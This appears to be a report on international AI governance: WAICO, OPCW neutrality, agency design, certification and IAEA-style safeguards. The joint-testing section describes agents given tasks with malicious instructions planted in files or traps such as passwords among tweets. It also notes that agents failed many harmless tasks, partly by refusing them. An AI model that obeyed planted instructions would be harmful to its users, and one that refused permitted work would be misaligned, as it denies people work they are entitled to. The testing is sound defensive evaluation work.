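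So far WAICO has little need to be even-handed, because its tasks do not include testing models. Unnamed officials said that joining would not bring "unnecessary constraints" on a country's AI development, according to 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). WAICO would need to be even-handed if it began to align members' technical standards. SESEC considers it an open question whether alignment would produce a real mix of approaches or lead members to adopt Chinese ones.

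WAICO is not value-neutral either. Its principles include respect for "the sovereignty of countries and the diversity of civilizations", which in practice favours letting each government decide, for instance, how its police use facial recognition. The Council of Europe's AI convention takes a different position on contested values, starting from human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, similarly contrasts WAICO's emphasis on technology transfer with the Western emphasis on safety and rights.

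### Altman's US-led forum

On 2 July 2026, two weeks before the signing in Shanghai, Sam Altman called in the Financial Times for a "simple framework" to govern advanced AI. Chesterman and Hall described it as a US-led forum that would include governments, independent technical experts and others. They thought this better than leaving every country to improvise alone, but because Altman had left out the UN, they warned that "simple cannot mean selective".

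The forum would have the same weakness as WAICO on non-alignment, since the United States would lead it as China would lead WAICO. China would have little reason to accept the forum's judgement of a Chinese model. The forum would also find it difficult to test both countries' models equally. Anyone can download many leading Chinese models, so its experts could test those without asking the Chinese government. They could test most leading American models only with the developer's cooperation, so they might learn more about the flaws of Chinese models.

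Independence is the more awkward problem because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed the forum. Chesterman and Hall complain that companies now attend meetings once reserved for governments, and object to Altman's talk of joining the leaders of the G7 and his AI "peers" at their summit in Évian, France. Altman's interest in the proposal doesn't make it wrong, and if the technical experts chose their own tests and published the results, those results might reflect badly on OpenAI.

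Chesterman and Hall's objection to selectiveness partly applies to their own plan, which would start with a coalition of willing states. They would answer that neither rival leads the coalition and that other states can join as it builds legitimacy. They also consider AI governance "primarily a public-private problem" rather than a contest between East and West. The Medicare breach fits that description, but the US order against two Anthropic models does not, because a government overruled a company. A neutral agency would need protection from both governments and companies.

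### The OPCW and Syria

The OPCW has faced the hardest test of neutrality, because it has had to decide whether a government with a powerful ally used chemical weapons. Its formal safeguards are good. Its founding convention bars staff from taking outside instructions and divides the seats on its Executive Council among regions. It sends samples to at least two laboratories from a network that includes Russian and Chinese ones, and laboratories in the network must pass regular proficiency tests.

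Syria joined the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for some attacks and the Islamic State group for others. In October 2017 it concluded that the government had used sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, complained that the investigators had not visited the town and had relied on evidence from the government's opponents. Russia vetoed three attempts that autumn to extend the team's mandate.

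In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. Russia, which has a veto on the Security Council, argued that this usurped the Council's role. The decision made the investigations possible but also gave Russia a legal reason to reject their findings.

The most bitter dispute was over the town of Douma, where dozens of people died on 7 April 2018. In 2019 the OPCW reported that it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical there, probably chlorine. Leaked documents showed that an OPCW engineer doubted that the gas cylinders had fallen from aircraft, and that another inspector had protested against changes to a draft report. Russia presented the leaks as evidence of a cover-up. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, replied that the two men did not have access to all the evidence, much of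 which investigators gathered later.

In January 2023, a separate OPCW team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on Douma, killing 43 people whom the team identified by name. The team relied on 70 samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images and simulations of the cylinders' fall. It also examined the Russian and Syrian theory that rebels had staged the scene, and found no concrete evidence for it.

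The evidence favours the OPCW on the substance of the dispute, and its findings against Islamic State make it hard to argue that it investigated only one side. But it mishandled its inspectors' dissent, because the public learned of their doubts from leaks rather than from an official report that answered them. An AI agency should expect its evaluators to disagree, and could attach any dissent to the finding along with a reply.

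The safeguards never convinced Russia, and probably no safeguards would have. The governments they needed to convince were those without a strong interest in the outcome. Most governments that took a position accepted the findings, but many did not take one. In April 2021, OPCW members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights in the organization, with 34 abstentions.

A state that rejects an agency's findings may also try to obtain them early. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with hacking equipment in their car. An AI agency would be an even more attractive target, since its files might include ways to make a model do something dangerous.

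### A finding before a trade summit

Suppose the agency discovers that a leading model can break into an electricity grid's control systems without human help. Members had agreed to treat this ability as a capability threshold. The American and Chinese presidents are due to sign a trade deal in a week.

Whether the model is Chinese or American, its home government will call an announcement sabotage. The other country's president wants the deal too, so both governments may prefer no announcement until the summit is over. The table shows how someone could still interfere despite each of the usual safeguards.

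| Device | Who could interfere | How |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral seat | The government that controls the servers | Cuts off access to the model before the agency can repeat its test |
| Ban on outside instructions | An evaluator's home government or former employer | Makes a private call to someone who hopes to work there again |
| Director whom the members choose | The director | Orders extra checks that take eight days |
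| Regional seats on the board | The United States and China together | Persuade their allies on the board to ask for more time |
| Published methods | Whoever writes the summary | Leaves the score unchanged but calls the danger "limited" |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | The developer | Challenges one reviewer after another until time runs out |

The director and the board are the weakest points, since either could delay the finding without breaking a rule. The board's regional balance can keep one rival from dominating the other, but it would not prevent such a delay here because both rivals want the same thing.

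Some designs would give political bodies a large role in handling possible violations. Under *Article III* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty for an International Superintelligence Agency, an Executive Council would report compliance matters to a conference of all the parties. There is good reason to involve governments, because they have to decide what to do about a violation, but they can debate their response after the warning has gone out.

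A fixed timetable would therefore protect the finding better than any of the measures in the table. The developer might get two days to point out factual errors while a second team repeated the test. The agency would notify every member's contact point on the third day and announce publicly on the fifth that the model had crossed the threshold, leaving out details that could help an attacker. The director could shorten this timetable but not extend it. The news would come out two days before the summit, and if anyone complained about the timing, the agency could show that the rule predated the summit.

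A short delay is sometimes safer, for example while a developer repairs a flaw that criminals could exploit. The statute could allow one if the director immediately sends every member the reasons in writing. Governments would be tempted to use this exception as a pretext, but they would at least have to persuade the director to justify the delay in writing.

A government would find it hardest to suppress a finding about a model whose weights were public, because laboratories elsewhere could repeat the test. If the model were closed, the agency might be the only outsider with access, so a government that silenced the agency could keep the finding secret.

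### Whether anyone can judge risk neutrally

A deeper objection is that measures like these cannot make an agency neutral, because how much risk to accept is a political choice. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made a broader version of this argument in 1961, when he said there were neutral countries but no neutral men. He wanted to replace the UN Secretary-General with three officials, one each from the Western, communist and non-aligned states, any of whom could have blocked a decision. An AI agency with an American and a Chinese co-director would have the same problem, because either could block a decision.

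Measuring what a model can do cannot be cleanly separated from deciding what to tolerate, although the usual reply is to give the first task to scientists and the second to governments. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they decide that the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.

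A simple calculation illustrates this. Let p be the probability, given the test results, that a model has crossed a threshold. A warning makes sense when the expected harm of silence exceeds the expected harm of a false alarm:

p × (harm of a missed danger) > (1 − p) × (harm of a false alarm)

If a false alarm and a missed danger are equally bad, the agency should warn when p, the probability that a model is dangerous, is above 50%. If a missed danger is ten times worse, it should warn when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Two honest evaluators could agree that p is 30% and still disagree about whether to publish a warning, and no further test of the model would settle their disagreement.

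People also weigh these harms differently depending on where they live. Mills reports that the UN's digital envoy, Amandeep Gill, has said researchers and developers in all of Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI. An African government may worry more about having too little AI than about a dangerous model, and a false alarm that led developers to withdraw a useful free model would do more harm there than in Germany.

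The objection therefore shows that an agency cannot be value-neutral, and one that claimed to be would mislead people. It does not rule out the other kinds of neutrality. Members could vote in advance on how sure the agency must be before it issues a warning, and the staff could then apply that threshold to American and Chinese models alike. The choice of threshold would be political, but nobody could adjust it after learning whose model had failed. Dag Hammarskjöld, the Secretary-General whom Khrushchev wanted to replace, gave a similar answer in a lecture at Oxford in 1961. He accepted that international officials would have opinions, but expected them not to let their sympathies influence how they applied principles the members had agreed on.

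Chesterman and Hall accept a version of this when they write that scientists "cannot be asked to resolve distributional and political questions alone". Choosing what to test for is still a political decision, though it is easy to overlook. An agency that tested only whether models help with cyberattacks and biological weapons would reflect the fears of rich countries, however fairly it scored the results. The statute could let any ten members from at least three regions add a test to the programme, so that African governments could seek, for example, a test of how often a model gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili or Hausa.

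## Whether one body should do both technical and governance work

An AI agency could do the technical work of measuring how often a model gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili without doing the governance work of deciding what error rate is acceptable. Marcus and Reuel wanted their agency to do both.

| Task | Kind of work | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Technical | Judging what existing research supports |
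| Testing models | Technical | Measuring what a model can do and how it behaves |
| Building audit tools | Technical | Writing software that others can use for tests |
| Safety research | Technical | Finding ways to make models more reliable and harder to misuse |
| Writing standards | Mixed | Specifying how to measure a danger and how much of it to accept |
| Sharing access and benefits | Mixed | Running models securely and choosing who may use them |
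| Advising governments | Governance | Recommending laws and policies |

Technical work involves value judgements, such as deciding what to test for. But evaluators can publish a result without telling a government how to respond.

### Four model institutions

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and nine other researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities similarly separated science and technology from rulemaking and enforcement. The first category included safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The second included setting safety standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They grouped these eight functions into four institutions, which could be new or part of existing organisations.

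| Institution | Main tasks | Precedents | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on opportunities and risks | IPCC | Little research to assess; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO, IAEA | Slow standard-setting; weak incentives to join; unclear scope |
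| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it | Gavi, the IAEA's reserve of reactor fuel | Lack of skills and infrastructure; spread of dangerous technology |
| AI Safety Project | Conduct technical safety research on a large scale | CERN, the ITER fusion project | Access to companies' models; loss of safety researchers at those companies |

The Commission would have much less research to assess than the IPCC. Ho and colleagues noted that 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers to write a recent IPCC assessment. Ho and colleagues also saw a conflict between including experts from many countries and reaching a meaningful consensus. The UN's scientific panel has since taken on most of the work proposed for the Commission.

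One suggestion for the Governance Organization is to start with a small group of frontier states where a risk is urgent, although other countries might then be harder to recruit. The scope of its standards is hard to define because the frontier moves quickly. A model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and widely available, so a standard that named particular models would soon cover the wrong ones.

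Companies closely guard the models the Safety Project would depend on, because a visiting researcher might copy one or learn how to rebuild it. Ho and colleagues thought outsiders could do some of the work, such as designing evaluations, through the interface customers use. Studying a model's inner workings requires the model itself, though perhaps not the newest one. Access has improved since they wrote. Key AI companies have committed to letting outside evaluators see their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

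Ho and colleagues also considered mergers. They called the Commission and the Safety Project an obvious pair and thought the Collaborative could absorb the Safety Project. They did not suggest merging the Governance Organization with any of the other three.

### Seven models

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models.

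| Model | Precedents | Example for AI | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | IPCC | Ho and colleagues' Commission | Experts disagree, and companies hold much of the data |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | OECD, G7 | Erdélyi and Goldsmith's organisation | Large groups are slow and settle for weak agreements |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | ICAO, World Trade Organization | Trager and colleagues' organisation | Standards may not keep up with AI |
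| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA safeguards | Chesterman's 2021 agency | AI is unlike nuclear material, and states would resist close oversight |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | A "Geotechnology Stability Board" | Help may come too late once a dangerous system is in use |
| International joint research | CERN | A "CERN for AI" | Companies may lose safety staff, and models may leak |
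| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi | Ho and colleagues' Collaborative | Dangerous technology may spread |

This list separates jobs that Ho and colleagues' Governance Organization would combine, such as aligning national rules and enforcing them. It also adds emergency response, which none of the four institutions covers and which would have mattered most in the Medicare breach.

The two reviews classify Marcus and Reuel's agency, the IAAI, differently. Ho and colleagues cite it as a proposal for a Governance Organization, while Maas and Villalobos place it under political consensus-building and norm-setting. The second label fits better, because Marcus and Reuel don't say the agency could monitor anyone. But neither label covers its technical work, such as developing tools for auditing chatbots and measuring misinformation. That work would fit something like Ho and colleagues'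 Safety Project, or the joint research category in Maas and Villalobos's seven-part scheme.

Maas and Villalobos suggest further study of four kinds of hybrid institution, including a regulator that also monitors compliance and a scientific consortium that also distributes benefits. Their list is open-ended, but none of the four combines joint research with norm-setting, as the IAAI would.

### The argument for combining them

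Marcus and Reuel argued that some rules need tools that companies may have little reason to build. They thought measuring misinformation, for example, would take considerable innovation that "may or may not be of sufficiently direct commercial interest".

This is a good argument for public funding, but the body that writes the rules doesn't have to build the tools. Governments have produced testing tools without a global agency. Britain's AI Security Institute created Inspect, a free program for testing models, and Singapore supports a similar one called Moonshot. Both come with many public tests already installed, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the July guidance from NAAIMES, the network of national AI institutes.

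A better argument for a single body is that testers often need a policy decision before they can score a test. Suppose a rule requires AI agents to protect personal data, and an agent sends a doctor a patient's record with the name still on it. The testers need to know whether that breaks the rule. National institutes faced this question when they tested agents together in 2025. If the people who write the rule work in another organisation, with its own meetings and priorities, the testers may wait months for an answer or decide for themselves.

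### Keeping science apart from policy

The IPCC tries to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive", a phrase Maas and Villalobos quote. If climate scientists recommended a carbon tax, everyone who disliked the tax would have a reason to attack the science. Ho and colleagues wanted a similar buffer between an AI commission's experts and governments. Governments can ask for changes to the IPCC's summaries, but these must be consistent with the underlying scientific report.

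Separating technical work from governance reduces political pressure on the technical work but does not end it. In December 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from "welcoming" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, even though the report did not recommend specific policies to them.

In food safety, two closely related bodies divide the technical and governance work. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization run an expert committee that assesses additives and drug residues in food. A separate body of governments, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, sets the international limits. Maas and Villalobos list Codex as a promising precedent that AI researchers have rarely discussed.

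The arrangement came under strain in 2012 over ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner. The experts had identified a level of residue they considered safe, and Codex adopted limits by 69 votes to 67. The European Union and China, which ban the drug, opposed the limits, and the EU also disputed the experts' data. But the experts did not have to vote on the limits, and their assessment would not have changed if Codex had rejected the limits.

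An AI agency could copy this arrangement, with evaluators who report what a model can do and a council of members that decides what to allow. That answers much of the objection to a joint body, as long as the council cannot dismiss the evaluators or edit their reports.

### Promoting and policing the same technology

Critics see a conflict between the IAEA's tasks of promoting nuclear energy and guarding against its military use, because an organisation that wants more reactors may be reluctant to report bad news about them. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office complained that the IAEA's aid programme had given more than $55 million in a decade to Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the US listed as sponsors of terrorism.

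The IAEA's record on Iran weakens the charge that providing technical aid compromises oversight. Its Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the Agency reduced its aid to the country the following year. The evidence from national regulators is more worrying. In 1974 the US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Japan kept its nuclear safety regulator inside the economy ministry, which promoted the industry, until after the Fukushima accident of 2011. A parliamentary inquiry then concluded that the industry had captured its regulators.

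The conflict would take a different form for AI. The IAEA often helps and inspects the same country, whereas an AI agency might train hospital staff in Kenya and examine a developer in California. Criticising the developer would not put the Kenyan programme at risk unless the developer supplied the programme's AI. Ho and colleagues suggest that their Collaborative could obtain its AI from frontier companies. An agency that relied on OpenAI for cheap models would hesitate to fail one of the company's models.

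Such an agency would probably fail a test that more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders set out in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have no significant commercial business with frontier companies beyond the evaluation, and no payment that depends on the findings.

Dropping the promotional work would deter many governments that want help with skills and infrastructure from joining. A separate fund with its own director, budget, suppliers and contracts could provide that help. The agency could still make membership a condition of receiving it, as Ho and colleagues suggest, which would give governments a reason to join.

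### Too many tasks for the staff

If Harris and Deb's 50 to 60 experts were split equally among the seven tasks in the first table, each task would get about eight people, but the report on a single joint test of AI agents by national institutes, described below, lists 70 contributors. Most of them presumably had other work too, but such a test still needs many people to design the test tasks, translate them and check the results.

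Splitting the tasks among several organisations would not create more experts, and each organisation would need its own managers and lawyers. But a body responsible only for testing could turn down requests for help with, say, school policy. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that several institutions with different functions would govern AI, and so far it has been right. An agency with a small budget would do best to start with testing and the standards most closely related to it, since the same people can do much of both.

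### A "CERN for AI"

The most ambitious technical proposals would create a shared laboratory modeled on CERN. Marcus has supported the idea, but people use the CERN name for very different plans, several of which Maas and Villalobos describe. Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wanted an open project whose collaborators would share data and knowledge freely. LAION, an open-source AI group, called for the United States and its allies to build a public supercomputer with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Charlotte Stix proposed a European version with a central headquarters and a network of laboratories that would do most of the research.

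At an international laboratory, researchers from outside the big companies could study large models and publish results that a company might prefer to keep private. The laboratory could also hire people from countries with no frontier developer. It would need no power over anyone, so states could found it without agreeing on any rules.

A public AI laboratory would compete with some of the world's richest companies for staff and chips, whereas CERN has no commercial rivals because no company builds particle colliders. LAION made its request in 2023, and by late 2024 xAI was running a supercomputer with about 100,000 chips. A public laboratory would need to expand constantly to keep up. It could spend its money better on safety research using slightly older models.

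Kaushik and Korda, whom Maas and Villalobos cite, object that a large government project needs a single goal, as the Manhattan Project had in building an atomic bomb, while AI safety researchers disagree about what they are trying to achieve. CERN is a partial answer to this objection, because two rival teams there, ATLAS and CMS, used the same accelerator with different detectors, and both found the Higgs boson. Researchers with different ideas about AI safety could likewise use the same computers to pursue different plans.

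Openness is a harder problem. CERN publishes its results, but a safety laboratory may discover how to make a model help with a cyberattack. Ho and colleagues would restrict access to such material and review findings before release, so their Safety Project would be much less open than Slusallek's.

The Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC) is the most far-reaching proposal. It would run the world's only facility for the most advanced AI, while a global moratorium would stop everyone else from building systems above a set level of computing power. The proposal depends on governance as well as research, since it would work only if someone enforced the moratorium. It revives the idea behind the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 proposal for international control of atomic power. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who concluded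 that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to secure American dominance. China would probably see MAGIC the same way if the facility grew out of an American company.

### A panel that only assesses evidence

The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published the narrowest proposal in October 2023, days before Britain's AI summit. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) describes a body that would regularly assess what AI can do, where it is heading and what risks it poses. The panel would deal only with safety and security, and would begin as a "purely fact-finding exercise". It would leave original research to national safety institutes and avoid taking on authority to regulate or make policy.

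Two of the seven co-authors, Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, led AI companies at the time, and companies have reasons to prefer a panel that cannot regulate them. But Suleyman and colleagues also intended this limit to make companies trust the panel enough to share detailed information, which they might withhold from a body that could later use it against them.

The UN's scientific panel follows part of this design by avoiding policy recommendations. This may make companies more willing to share information, but they can still refuse.

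### What joint testing has produced

The network of national AI institutes has done the most technical work of any international group of governments. It ran its first joint test in November 2024. The second compared how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third was the largest and tested AI agents. The network released the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

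*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the full design. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The teams gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction, or the task included a trap, such as a password among tweets the user wanted to post. The agents used simulated tools, so they moved no real money or data.

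Human reviewers marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. Two further AI models judged the same attempts, to find out whether machines could replace the reviewers.

| Model | Role | Measure | Range across languages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | Agent | Passed | 33–57% | 46% |
| B (smaller, open) | Agent | Passed | 14–35% | 23% |
| C (larger, closed) | Judge | Disagreed with humans | 15–36% | 23% |
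| D (smaller, open) | Judge | Disagreed with humans | 23–41% | 28% |

The pass rates look alarming, but they don't mean that model B did something harmful 77% of the time. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use a tool. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The sample was small as well. If an agent passes 46% of 156 tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is:

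1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.08

That is about eight percentage points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. Each agent also attempted each task only once per language.

The AI judges were usually too lenient, and in one case they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An agency that relied on AI judges to save money would therefore make more mistakes for some members than for others.

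Britain led the other part of the exercise, on cyberattacks. Teams from Britain, the EU and Australia gave two open models hacking problems and varied the settings. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. One model became less accurate when the testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other hardly changed. Software faults affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have understated their abilities.

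These gains in method would have been hard for a single institute to produce, since the language tests needed native speakers from several countries. But the institutes did not name the models and aimed to improve testing rather than to judge any product, so nobody could use the results to warn the public or hold a developer to a rule. The nine participants that Seah and colleagues list do not include the United States.

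Maas and Villalobos cite research by von Ingersleben, who found that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. The low stakes of technical work may have made the experts' cooperation easier. If so, a body that did both technical and governance work might lose some of that cooperation once its tests began to have legal consequences.

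The July guidance from the NAAIMES network covers only technical matters. It recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a sample of answers, which is consistent with the joint test's findings. It does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or measures of how a model tends to behave. AISI reports that the network's members will work on further guidance next, with particular attention to agents.

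The guidance also leaves out how to interpret results. Evaluators in different countries can follow the same method and get the same score, but no international body has decided what score should worry them.

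## What powers the agency would have: advice, standards, certification or inspection

An international agency that decided which test scores should concern its members would also need a way to act on those scores. Its powers could range from publishing warnings to having the right to inspect data centres. Each additional power would make the agency more useful in a crisis but give governments another reason not to join.

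### A scale of powers

The table runs from the weakest power to the strongest.

| Power | What the agency may do | What a member gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Publish evidence or recommendations | Almost nothing, though it may have to explain why it ignored them | IPCC |
| Standards | Write rules that members either follow or openly reject | The freedom to depart from common rules quietly | ICAO |
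| Reporting | Require facts from governments by a deadline | Some secrecy | WHO |
| Certification | Judge whether a country's laws and regulator are good enough | The last word on its own regulation | Financial Action Task Force |
| Inspection | Enter sites, take measurements and read records | Control over who enters, and perhaps some secrets | IAEA |
| Approval | Allow or forbid a project | The right to develop the technology on its own | International Seabed Authority |

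The International Seabed Authority decides who may explore for minerals under the high seas. States could accept that fairly easily because none of them owned the seabed there. AI laboratories already have owners, so states would find it much harder to accept an agency with similar power over AI.

Advice, standards, certification and inspection are listed in order of how far the agency intrudes, but a less intrusive power can hurt a country more. A government may care more about a certificate that decides whether its country can sell products abroad than about an inspection that carries no penalty.

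### The calls for an "IAEA for AI"

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever predicted in "Governance of Superintelligence" that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". They wanted an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers deployed their models, which would put it near the top of the scale from advice to inspection. It would cover only projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, and would leave matters such as what an AI may say to individual countries.

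UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters in June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create one. In July he told the Security Council that ICAO and the IPCC were also possible models. The three bodies have very different powers, so he left open what the agency could do.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the BRICS countries also called for international governance of AI in 2023. That summer, Trager and colleagues wrote that people making such calls seemed to have "only nascent ideas" of what would be feasible. Chesterman had already published a design in 2021, but few of the new supporters gave as much detail.

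Altman returned to the idea at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI, and stressed that it should respond quickly to changing circumstances. The IAEA is an odd choice to copy for speed, because its members took 13 years from its founding to agree on a model for comprehensive inspections, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. By July, Altman was proposing a US-led forum instead.

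### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA's powers of inspection come mostly from agreements that states sign under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In that treaty, almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. The system works in six steps:

1. The state declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA and explains how its nuclear plants are designed.
2. Each plant keeps accounts of the material that enters and leaves. It regularly takes stock, and the state sends the IAEA an itemised list.
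3. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They count and weigh items, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect movements between visits.
4. If the state has also accepted the Additional Protocol, it must declare related activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice or less.
5. If inspectors find a violation, the Director General reports it to the Board of Governors, which decides whether the state has broken its agreement and calls on it to put things right.
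6. The Board reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members uses its veto.

IAEA members approved the model for the Additional Protocol in 1997, after inspectors in Iraq had discovered a secret weapons programme alongside the country's declared plants. More than 140 countries now have an additional protocol in force. An AI agency that inspected only declared sites could also miss activity elsewhere, however careful its checks.

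The accounting in the second step depends on a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but seals and cameras are still essential because measurement errors can hide a theft. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and ends with 514 kg. The missing 6 kg, slightly less than the 8 kg the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, might be a theft or a measurement error. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and a 1% error on that amount is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs.

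IAEA staff also compare what a state has declared with inspection results and other information, such as news reports and tips from other governments (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). They reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

The IAEA's inspection system is a poor precedent for frontier AI because it mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not acquire them, whereas an AI agency would most need to inspect the countries already in the lead. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which civilian plants to open to inspection. The United States and China could also veto any Security Council action against themselves.

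### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty because their International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies. They suggest that its minimum standards could require each country to license three things:

- AI models whose training uses more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ operations
- companies that train such models
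- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips

A company would tell its national regulator about a large model before building it, including what data and hardware it planned to use. The company or an outside evaluator would assess the risks, and the regulator would control the conditions of release. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. Because these duties begin before training, they would cover a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI did in the Medicare breach.

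The organisation would then assess whether each country had such rules and enforced them. In the example below, Country A has a certificate and Country B does not.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| National rules | Licences for large models, their developers and data centres | No licences |
| Selling a medical scanner that contains its own AI | Other certified countries admit it | Certified countries refuse it |
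| Using the other country's AI in a scanner | The scanner would lose access to certified markets | Using A's AI would not help if the scanner also contains B's |
| Buying advanced chips from certified countries | Allowed, subject to other export rules | Refused |
| Foreign officials | They examine the regulator, not the companies | None |

Country A gives up the freedom to set weaker rules and to buy cheaper AI products from Country B. It also risks losing its certificate if the organisation decides that Country A's regulator has become lax. In return, it gains some protection from risky products made elsewhere.

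Country B has to compare the cost of regulation with the cost of exclusion. Suppose it exports $10 billion of AI products a year and adequate regulation would cost it $1 billion. If certified countries buy 70% of those exports, exclusion would cost Country B $7 billion in sales, which gives it a strong reason to join. If they buy only 5%, it would lose $500 million and might stay out. The break-even share is higher than 10%, because $1 billion in lost sales means less than $1 billion in lost profit. The scheme therefore needs some large markets from the start.

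A country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies but still impose any penalties itself. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspectors to lift inspectors, since few passengers would be reassured by a sign saying that the owner had inspected the lift.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), one of their models, shows that such pressure can work without a treaty. It reviews countries' rules against money laundering and publishes lists of those with serious weaknesses, which makes foreign banks wary of doing business there. Pakistan, which was on one of the lists from 2018 to 2022, passed several new laws to get off it. But FATF has been gentler with powerful countries. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States their lowest mark for its rules on hidden company owners, yet FATF never listed it. An AI organisation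 might treat a lax American regulator just as gently.

A ban is also harder to enforce on software, because customs officers cannot stop a download the way they can stop a scanner. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to develop further to address this. They also warn that if a few key markets left, others could follow one after another.

### Which nuclear tools suit AI

Krawec, who did her research on a fellowship, examines 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses, without taking a side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". She looks for an equivalent of each tool in model development and in computing hardware. She then asks how technically difficult the equivalent would be, whether it would need several governments to cooperate, who would want to use it, and how soon it could start. Her paper discusses three of the tools in detail.

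| IAEA tool | Version for AI | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source database | Public database of company announcements, research, patents, leaks and chip shipments | High | Needs no one's permission |
| Voluntary reports by states | Extra reports by developers on incidents, audits and safety tests | Medium | Depends on companies' goodwill |
| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low | Needs a central body with the power to demand it |

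The IAEA's database automatically collects news articles, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries for the countries they cover. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build something similar for AI quite soon.

Developers already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and these are a partial equivalent of the voluntary reports. Krawec suggests that the threat of legislation could persuade developers to add more.

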